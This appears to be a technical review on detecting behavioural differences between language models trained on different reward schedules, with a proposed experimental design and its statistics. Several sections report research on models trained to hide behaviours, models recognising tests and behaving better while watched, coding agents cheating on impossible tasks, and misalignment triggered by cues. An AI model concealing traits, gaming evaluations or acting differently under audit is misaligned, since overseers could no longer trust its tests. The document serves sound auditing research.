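| Qwen2.5 with 14 or 32 billion parameters | 63.1% | 50% |
| One model with two different sampling methods | 50.0% to 59.6% | 50% |

Two models trained from the same starting point on the same rewards would probably be harder to tell apart than two sizes of Qwen. The last row shows that even a change in how one model samples its words can raise accuracy to almost ten points above chance, so both models need identical sampling settings.

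Classifier accuracy can also understate an important difference. One of the two question-answering agents answers from memory about 13 times as often as the other, but a classifier given only whether a response used search, memory or neither could identify the agent at most about 58% of the time (author's calculation).

More often, a classifier's high accuracy overstates how much the models' behaviour differs. Sun and colleagues found that shuffling the words of each response barely reduced accuracy, so much of the signal is in which words a model uses and how often. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) shows how small these differences can be. It searches for contexts in which one model predicts text better than another, and finds features such as exclamation marks after emotional statements. A classifier could reach 90% accuracy using quirks like these, even though no user would care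 about them.

Rewriting both models' responses in a common style before classifying them removes some of these quirks, but not all differences. Sun and colleagues' classifier still scored over 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the text. So researchers who get a high score should also ask whether the difference would change what a user learns, does or risks.

### Putting the difference into words

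Several tools now use language models to describe how two models differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two of them. In the first, a language model lists the differences between the two models' responses to each prompt. The method then groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis. The second starts from interpretable features in the activations of a separate model as it reads the responses. Both methods used 1,000 prompts from real conversations, and a judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 more.

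Kempf and colleagues use two measures to score a hypothesis about how models' behaviour differs. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour distinguishes the responses, and accuracy is how often it identifies the right model on those prompts. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. Earlier work combined the two measures into one score, the rate of correct verdicts minus the rate of wrong ones. By that method, this hypothesis would score the same as one describing a trivial difference that applies to every prompt but identifies the right model only 51.7% of the time (author's calculation).

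Both tools failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but not the assumption, which rarely showed in the responses because few of the prompts were likely to elicit it. Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens on which two models' probabilities differ most, but mainly found formatting differences.

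Any tool that proposes many differences will produce false alarms. If an experimenter tests 20 independent traits at the usual 5% level and the models don't differ on any of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will look significant (author's calculation). Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, handle this more carefully than most:

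1. They divide the prompts into topics, and both models respond to the same prompts.
2. For each topic, a language model sees about 20 pairs of responses and proposes a difference.
3. A second language model receives the proposed difference and new responses one at a time, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each one fits.
4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the two models.
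5. A correction for multiple tests keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences to 5%.

The correction, known as Benjamini–Hochberg, ranks the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

It accepts that result and every one ranked above it. With 20 traits, a single difference would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to be accepted on its own.

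Pope and colleagues applied the method to three kinds of modified model. The table shows how many of the proposed differences passed, averaged over three runs:

| Modification | Personality and values (135) | Open-ended completions (50) | Common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

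The zero is reassuring because 135 uncorrected tests would produce about seven false positives if there were no differences (author's calculation). The model with ten edited facts is the closest case to the problem of matched models. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" found almost no change, but in longer responses the edited model drifted towards politics in Albania and the Soviet Union. One of the edited facts involved Tirana, the Albanian capital.

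Pope and colleagues point out that a difference can pass without being an accurate description. It only has to help the second model guess correctly, so one statement often combines tone, style and content. The method is also based on typical responses, so it can miss rare failures.

### Traits that no reward targeted

A more direct approach is to choose a trait that no reward measured and count how often each model shows it. For refusal, the prompts are harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky. For flattery, a user might present poor work and ask for praise. For candour, a question might lack a necessary fact, and the measure is how often the model admits that the fact is missing. Refusal is always worth testing, because even training on arithmetic can weaken it.

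The scoring rule can distort the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used an established test in which a user asks a model whether it is sure of its answer. The original scorer detects apologetic language, so it can't distinguish a model that apologises and changes its answer from one that apologises but keeps it. The researchers had to add a second scorer that checked whether the answer had changed.

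Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates tests of a single trait. It takes a description of the trait, invents scenarios, acts out the user and any tools, and has a judge score each conversation. Anthropic tested it on ten versions of Claude instructed to behave oddly, and it distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, and a manual check found that the ordinary model did so about as often.

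The choice of judge strongly affects how closely the scores match human ones. On 40 conversations that people had also scored, the correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for the best of 11 judge models and 0.23 for the worst. The odd behaviours were mostly strong, so the result of nine out of ten is weak evidence of how well Bloom would detect a subtle difference between two reward schedules.

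A model can also pass a trait test and fail a slightly different one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They then asked it eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and measured how often its answers were harmful or hostile. The rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the coding data, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave such answers 22.3% of the time.

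The cue can also be a topic. Another model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Its score on a general truthfulness test matched the original model's.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o in stages, first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless examples. Misalignment almost disappeared on the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high but still only around ten answers in 2,400 (author's calculation). This is far less than in the mixed runs, possibly because the harmless data came last, but the amounts of data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

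These experiments used SFT on examples chosen to cause harm, so reward schedules may not have such dramatic effects, but the experiments do show how to choose test prompts. A comparison of accuracy-first and brevity-first models should include questions in the exact format of each training stage, including its length instructions, on topics that neither stage covered. If an early stage left a habit tied to that format, ordinary questions might never reveal it.

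### Letting one model audit another

An audit can find problems that nobody thought to list. The most widely used tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. An auditor model receives a short scenario, plays the user, simulates any tools, and adapts to what the model under test does. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen traits. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 scenarios. Running each scenario with two auditors and scoring each transcript with three judges gives 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores per model.

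The scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many scenarios happen to encourage each behaviour. They suit a comparison of matched models, as long as the rest of the audit stays the same. Slater and colleagues found that giving the auditor extra material could change the scores considerably. They measured how often coding agents cheated on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the auditor had a real codebase to draw on, the score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and target. When it had records of the target's earlier behaviour on a related test, the score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 for another pair.

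The records came with a summary of the related test, and most of that rise came from the summary, which had nearly the same effect on its own. One paragraph in the auditor's instructions can therefore change a score by several points while the model under test stays the same. The three judges agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Capable models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's changes to Petri's scenarios, together with a filter for unrealistic messages, reduced signs that Claude models recognised the test by a median of 47.3%. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied the auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real deployments, which raised their measure of how well audits pass for real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. They found no significant change in cheating, whereas Slater and colleagues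 found less cheating in three of four pairs with the same materials. Making an audit more realistic may therefore also change what it measures.

Petri 3.0 incorporates Bloom and has an add-on that runs tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Anthropic has handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

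The best evidence on how much audits miss comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times per set of tools and could make ten guesses each time:

| Tools available to the agent | Hidden behaviour found |
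|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that starts many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Petri's summaries lowered the agent's average success rate but helped it identify some behaviours. The agent identified models that defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. The standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so many other traits have little chance to appear.

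For matched models, these rates could be too low or too high. An audit is easier when nobody has trained the model to conceal anything, as would be the case for an accuracy-first model. But AuditBench's behaviours were strong and deliberate, and an accidental effect of a reward schedule could be much weaker and so harder to detect. In either case, an audit that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none.

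Repeating each scenario reduces the noise. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that Petri's scores for small local models became stable after ten repeats. But that study compared ordinary models with versions that had their refusals removed, and a subtler difference would need more repeats. Longer conversations may also be necessary. *Alignment Forecasting* suggests, without testing it, that a short exchange rarely creates enough pressure for a trained tendency to show.

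### Looking inside the models

Internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads and writes, could reveal a difference that no response has shown yet. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, used them to follow two behaviours through training: repeating the same text in a loop, and sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour they selected the internal units that best predicted it and found the few directions, $U$, that captured most of the variation in those units. They then compared two checkpoints $a$ and $b$ by the overlap

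$$S(a,b) = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_a^{\top} U_b \rVert_F^2$$

where $r$ is the number of directions. The overlap is 1 if both checkpoints use the same directions for the behaviour and 0 if the directions are at right angles.

SFT moved these directions substantially. Training on rewards mostly left them in place and changed how often the model entered the states linked to the behaviour, or how strongly those states affected its output. If this holds for other behaviours, two reward schedules could produce models that have nearly the same internal directions but behave differently. An experimenter would then have to measure how each model uses the directions, because comparing only the directions would miss the difference.

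Another approach trains a dictionary of interpretable features on both models and looks for features that only one of them has, but it can also produce false positives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one whose direction has rotated during fine-tuning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends using such a method only to suggest differences, which other tests then have to confirm.

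The results on AuditBench support this caution. The best tools that used internal activations beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours, but none did as well overall as the best tools that used only prompts and responses. For matched models, tools that use activations may be most useful for suggesting what to test, especially for behaviours that rarely show in the text, such as the assumption about the user's gender.

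### Training both models again

The last measure is how each model changes under the same further training. This can reveal differences that don't show in current behaviour. For example, the two models discussed earlier refused about equally often, but their refusal rates differed after both learned arithmetic. The experimenter trains copies, so the originals stay available for other tests.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* compares two pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2 that both answered 3.5% of arithmetic problems correctly. After the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

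The researchers also used rewards decided by a coin toss. These rewards don't indicate which answers are correct, so any improvement has to come from what the model and the prompt already contain. This helps when comparing matched models, because both might learn the same skill from informative rewards, which would hide the difference between them.

A checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained an average of 4.3 points from random rewards, and one from slightly later gained 26.8. Four of the later checkpoint's eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and were responsible for its gain. When runs vary this much, eight per model are too few to compare models reliably. If half of all runs succeed, the standard error is 18 percentage points for the share of successes among eight runs and 25 for the difference between two models' shares (author's calculation).

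The prompts also affect this test. The researchers trained one checkpoint on questions made of random tokens. When an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded these questions, the best run's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Two models could therefore respond differently because one is more familiar with the instruction's wording, so it would be wise to try several wordings.

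The study excluded models that had already been post-trained, on the grounds that earlier training signals would make the results hard to interpret. Every accuracy-first or brevity-first model has been post-trained in this sense. The influence of earlier training is a serious problem when measuring a model's hidden ability, but less of one when testing for path dependence, because the test is meant to detect the influence of earlier rewards.

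## How could the effect of the route be isolated?

Behavioural tests can show how two models differ, but attributing the difference to the route requires models whose training differed only in the order of the rewards. Published comparisons have also changed the reward itself, the training text or the length of training. The following experiment is therefore a proposal.

### One start, three schedules

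The experiment starts from a single checkpoint, after SFT, that can already earn both rewards some of the time. Copies of it train on three schedules. Each cell gives the weight on accuracy, then the weight on brevity:

| Schedule | Steps 1–300 | Steps 301–600 | Steps 601–1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Brevity first | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
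| Both together | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Each reward's weights add up to 600 in every row. Neither weight ever falls to zero, because a model trained on brevity alone could learn to give empty answers, and GRPO can't reinforce correct answers that the model never writes.

All runs have the same last 600 steps, much as *Similar Models Learn Differently* gave its branches identical later training. Without this common phase, the runs would end on different objectives, and a difference between them might reflect only the most recent reward.

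Several other settings have to stay the same:

- **Prompts.** Steps 301–600 repeat the prompts of steps 1–300, so every prompt gets the same total weight on each reward.
- **Reference model.** Every run keeps the starting checkpoint as its reference model and never resets it.
- **Learning rate.** It stays constant. A falling rate would give the first reward larger updates than the second, and could freeze a difference that more training would have removed.
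- **Optimiser.** Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, which could carry an early reward into the common phase. Schulz reset Adam between phases so that only the weights carried the history forward, and the same reset makes sense at step 600.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal pressure, however, because GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward. If the two rewards are independent and equally variable, the both-together runs get about 17% more pressure towards each reward over the first 600 steps (author's calculation). Normalising each reward separately before applying the weights, as GDPO does, but omitting GDPO's final rescaling, would remove this imbalance from the advantages. Adam would bring some of it back, because it also rescales updates. The main comparison should therefore be between the accuracy-first and brevity-first runs, whose weights mirror each other, with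 the both-together runs as a baseline.

### Why picking matched runs can mislead

The schedule may have affected the final scores. If it did, comparing only the runs that finished with equal scores can create a difference in behaviour that the schedule didn't cause. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, describe the same mistake in political science, where researchers often control for a variable that their own treatment could have changed, or drop observations because of it.

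Suppose that half the runs on each schedule happen to learn to check their work, whatever the order of rewards. Checking adds four points of accuracy, and so does training on accuracy first:

| | Checks its work | Doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 78% | 74% |
| Brevity first | 74% | 70% |

Runs from the two schedules have equal accuracy only at 74%. Among those runs, every brevity-first model checks its work and no accuracy-first model does. The schedule had no effect on checking, even though this difference looks like strong path dependence.

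Picking one checkpoint from each run has the same problem. It also lets the length of training vary. If an accuracy-first model at step 900 matches a brevity-first model at step 1,150, the extra 250 steps might explain any difference in behaviour.

To guard against selection effects, experimenters can choose the stopping point before training and report every run at that point, alongside the matched subset. If the behaviour differs only in the matched subset, selection is the most likely cause.

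Pilot runs can mostly remove the need to discard runs to make final scores match. The experimenter lengthens the common phase for all three schedules until their average scores agree within, say, one point, then trains new runs at that length with new seeds. The schedules' average scores then match. If the averages never agree in the pilots, the order of rewards has a lasting effect on the scores, and the experiment can't cleanly separate that from an effect on other behaviour.

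A second comparison should match the models on KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, measured on a fixed set of prompts. One schedule may move the model further than the other, and side effects such as lost refusals could grow with that distance. If a gap in behaviour disappears at equal divergence, distance is a plausible explanation. If the gap remains, the models have probably moved in different directions.

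This comparison can't replace the main one, because the divergence results from training, so selecting on it carries the same risk. Divergence can also build up over more tokens in longer responses, so the experimenter should report it per token as well as per response.

### Is it the rewards or the responses?

A reward schedule changes which responses training reinforces, and therefore which responses the model writes next. Recorded responses can separate the two effects.

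One way is to save every response from the first 600 steps of a both-together run, then train two new copies of the starting checkpoint on them in the same order, one with the accuracy-first weights and the other with the brevity-first weights. A program can compute both rewards from the saved text, so rescoring takes almost no compute. If the two copies still behave differently, the order of rewards is enough to cause a difference. If they behave alike while the ordinary runs differ, the difference depends on the responses that each model wrote for itself.

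The idea comes from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which a passive agent trains on the same batches as an active one but never generates its own. Schulz recounts that the passive agent fails to learn the task, although the active agent succeeds. Copies trained on recorded responses may therefore do badly overall, so it is fairer to compare them with each other than with models that wrote their own responses. For this reason, the recorded responses should come from a run that neither copy is imitating.

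The responses can matter a lot. In Schulz's first experiment, copies that only imitated recorded answers gained nearly as much as copies that had received the rewards.

The same method can show what carries a difference through the common phase. *Probe with Participation Trophies* took two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, and trained each on both checkpoints' responses with random rewards. These are the average gains in accuracy, in percentage points, over 16 runs per cell:

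| Responses written by | Earlier checkpoint learns | Later checkpoint learns |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Both the learner and the responses made a difference, and the largest gain came from combining them. At step 600 of the proposed experiment, one could likewise train the accuracy-first and brevity-first models on each other's responses as well as their own. If the final behaviour depends on which model is trained, the effect of the route is in the weights. If it depends on which model's responses are used, the effect persists mainly because each model keeps producing its own training data.

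### Count training runs, not prompts

In a comparison of schedules, the unit of analysis is the training run, so one run per schedule gives a sample size of one for each schedule, no matter how many prompts the trained model answers.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) compared different training data for a model that reasons in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured. The usual margin of error for a test of that size, about 3.4 points, accounts only for the choice of questions.

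Those were SFT runs, and reinforcement learning results can vary less from run to run. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a small model to locate items on a screen, three GRPO runs from the same checkpoint differed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations between seeds of about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter programming model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

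But models that differ only in their training seed can match on accuracy and still differ by a thousand tokens per response. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *QLPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO on three seeds, with no reward for length. Average accuracy was 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while average response length was 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076. A difference between schedules has to be large compared with such differences between seeds before it can be attributed to the schedule.

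Runs with different scores can also behave the same way. All three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs reasoned in Greek, including the one whose score fell. The noise differs between behaviours, so the pilot runs need to measure it separately for each.

A permutation test compares the two kinds of variation directly. The experimenter computes the gap between the average behaviour of the two schedules, then reassigns the schedule labels to the runs in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large. With three runs on each schedule, there are

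$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

ways to assign the labels. Even if every accuracy-first run refuses more often than every brevity-first run, the mirror-image assignment gives an equally large gap, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.1. More prompts can't lower this limit, but more runs can (author's calculation):

| Runs per schedule | Lowest p-value, independent runs | Lowest p-value, paired runs |
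|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

The last column applies if each accuracy-first run has a brevity-first partner with the same prompt order. The test can then swap labels only within pairs, which leaves fewer possible assignments. Pairing can still help by removing variation that the partners share, but it needs more runs to reach the same minimum p-value. Schulz's eight pairs all differed in the same direction, which gives the p-value of 0.008 in the table.

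Five independent runs per schedule are enough to test one behaviour chosen in advance. If the experimenter tests ten behaviours and only one differs between schedules, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction requires a p-value of 0.005 or less, which takes six runs per schedule (author's calculation).

A test that can reach a low p-value may still miss a real effect. The usual approximation for the number of runs per schedule is

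$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference one wants to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, $z_\alpha + z_\beta$ is about 2.8. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, Verma calculates that a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per schedule, a 3-point difference 44 and a 2-point difference 99. He warns that neither the variation between checkpoints of one run nor the sampling error of the test can stand in for $\sigma$. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 1,000 tokens in Chen and colleagues' setting would take about 19 runs per schedule (author's calculation).

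The formula assumes roughly normal variation. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, caution that departures from such assumptions can make the estimated error rates wrong. Two good runs and one collapse, as in the Greek experiment, don't look normally distributed. The permutation test avoids that assumption, but the number of runs needed remains a rough estimate.

### Three rewards, three seeds and no clear winner

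*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily differences between random seeds can obscure a ranking of rewards. The researchers trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They compared three rewards: one for an exactly correct answer, one for word overlap with the correct answer, and the overlap reward with a minimum of 0.1 for any well-formatted answer.

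Each reward had three seeds. The computing budget limited the first seed's runs to 180 steps, the second's to 230 and the third's to 312. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, first for the best checkpoint up to step 180 and then for the best in the whole run:

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 30.1 → 30.1 | 26.4 → 26.4 | 24.9 → 31.8 |
| Overlap | 31.3 → 31.3 | 28.3 → 29.1 | 31.8 → 35.2 |
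| Overlap with minimum | 32.2 → 32.2 | 29.2 → 31.3 | 30.8 → 30.9 |

Up to step 180, the exact-match reward is last on every seed. Over the full run on seed 44, it overtakes the overlap reward that has a minimum. The overlap reward with a minimum beats the one without on the first two seeds and trails it on the third. A researcher who trained only on seed 44 would therefore have recommended a different reward from one who trained only on seed 42.

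The strength of the evidence also depends on which hypothesis is tested. If the reward made no difference, the chance that one named in advance would finish last on all three seeds is $(1/3)^3$, or 0.037. Jayadas and colleagues had singled out the exact-match reward before the test but hadn't registered a prediction that it would lose. Counting a first-place finish on every seed as well raises the chance to 0.074, and counting a last-place finish on every seed by any of the three rewards raises it to 0.111. A permutation test of exact match against either overlap reward, treating the runs as independent, gives a p-value of 0.2 (author's calculation). So there is some evidence that the exact-match reward is worse at step 180, but it is weaker than three losses out of three might suggest.

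Checkpoint selection adds further doubt, because each reported score comes from the best of roughly 18 to 31 checkpoints, chosen using the same benchmarks. This inflates all the scores, perhaps unequally, as Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge. They also can't rule out that the exact-match reward merely starts slowly, since accuracy with that reward on seed 44 rose by 6.9 points after step 180.

By the end of the seed 44 runs, the exact-match model and the overlap model with a minimum were within a point of each other on accuracy, but they behaved differently in training. The exact-match model made 6.2 searches per question and the overlap model made 4.3. About 1% of the overlap model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 36% of the exact-match model's. This comparison can't show that the route caused the difference, because the models had different rewards throughout and there is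 only one such pair.

In the proposed experiment, every run should stop at the same step so that the effects of seed and run length are not confused. Six runs on each of the three schedules would make 18. Jayadas and colleagues paid $120 to $140 for a run of about 312 steps. At that rate, 18 runs of 1,200 steps would cost around $9,000 for a model of this size (author's calculation), not counting pilots or recorded-response controls.

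### A lasting difference or slow convergence?

The common phase has to be long enough for a temporary difference to fade. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, offer a way to set a minimum length. They model a reward curve that starts slowly, rises quickly and then levels off:

$$R(t) = R_\infty - (R_\infty - R_0)(1 + \omega t)\,e^{-\omega t}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting reward, $R_\infty$ is the level it approaches, and $\omega$ sets the speed. The curve fitted the training rewards of three models with an $R^2$ of at least 0.91. It is steepest at $t = 1/\omega$, so one can estimate $\omega$ from a pilot run. If reward in the common phase rises fastest after 60 steps, about 4% of the rise remains after 300 steps and 0.3% after 480 (author's calculation).

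This shows only when the reward has settled, and the behaviour may still be changing. In the earlier model with two correct answers, the balance between search and memory was still changing when accuracy reached 99%. The derivation also assumes that the average reward fully describes the policy, which would rule out path dependence from the start.

So the experimenter also has to track the gap in behaviour, by extending the common phase and measuring it at equal intervals. If the gap approaches a limit exponentially, three successive measurements $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ give an estimate of that limit:

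$$d_\infty = \frac{d_0 d_2 - d_1^2}{d_0 + d_2 - 2d_1}$$

If the gap shrinks from 12 to 6 to 3 points, its estimated limit is zero, whereas gaps of 12, 9 and 7.5 points give a limit of 6 (author's calculation). Small measurement errors can change the estimate a lot, so it needs gaps averaged over many runs and preferably measured at more than three times.

Some differences seem to persist through further training. *WinDOM* reports that models which began GRPO from a later SFT checkpoint, after SFT had saturated, didn't catch up even with more GRPO steps. That difference was in scores, but a difference in behaviour that no reward measures could persist in the same way.

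The possible results then have fairly clear interpretations:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Scores match, behaviour differs more between schedules than seeds can explain, and the gap levels off above zero | Evidence for path dependence |
| Scores match, and the confidence interval for the gap lies within a margin set in advance | Evidence against path dependence in that behaviour |
| The gap shrinks towards zero as the common phase lengthens | Slow convergence |
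| The gap appears only among runs picked for their equal scores | Probably selection |
| Behaviour and scores both differ | The schedule matters, but the scores could explain the behaviour |

If convergence is slow, the order of rewards would still affect the model released by a developer who stops training early, although a longer final phase would remove this effect.

Failing to find a difference between schedules is not enough to count as evidence against path dependence. With six runs per schedule, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.3 standard deviations on either side of the measured gap (author's calculation). If refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, even a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of 6 points.

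A few runs expected to show a difference would also help. For example, the first 300 steps could add a small reward for admitting that a question lacks a necessary fact, and later steps could drop it. If the tests can't distinguish these models from the others, finding no difference between the accuracy-first and brevity-first models would be weak evidence that none exists.
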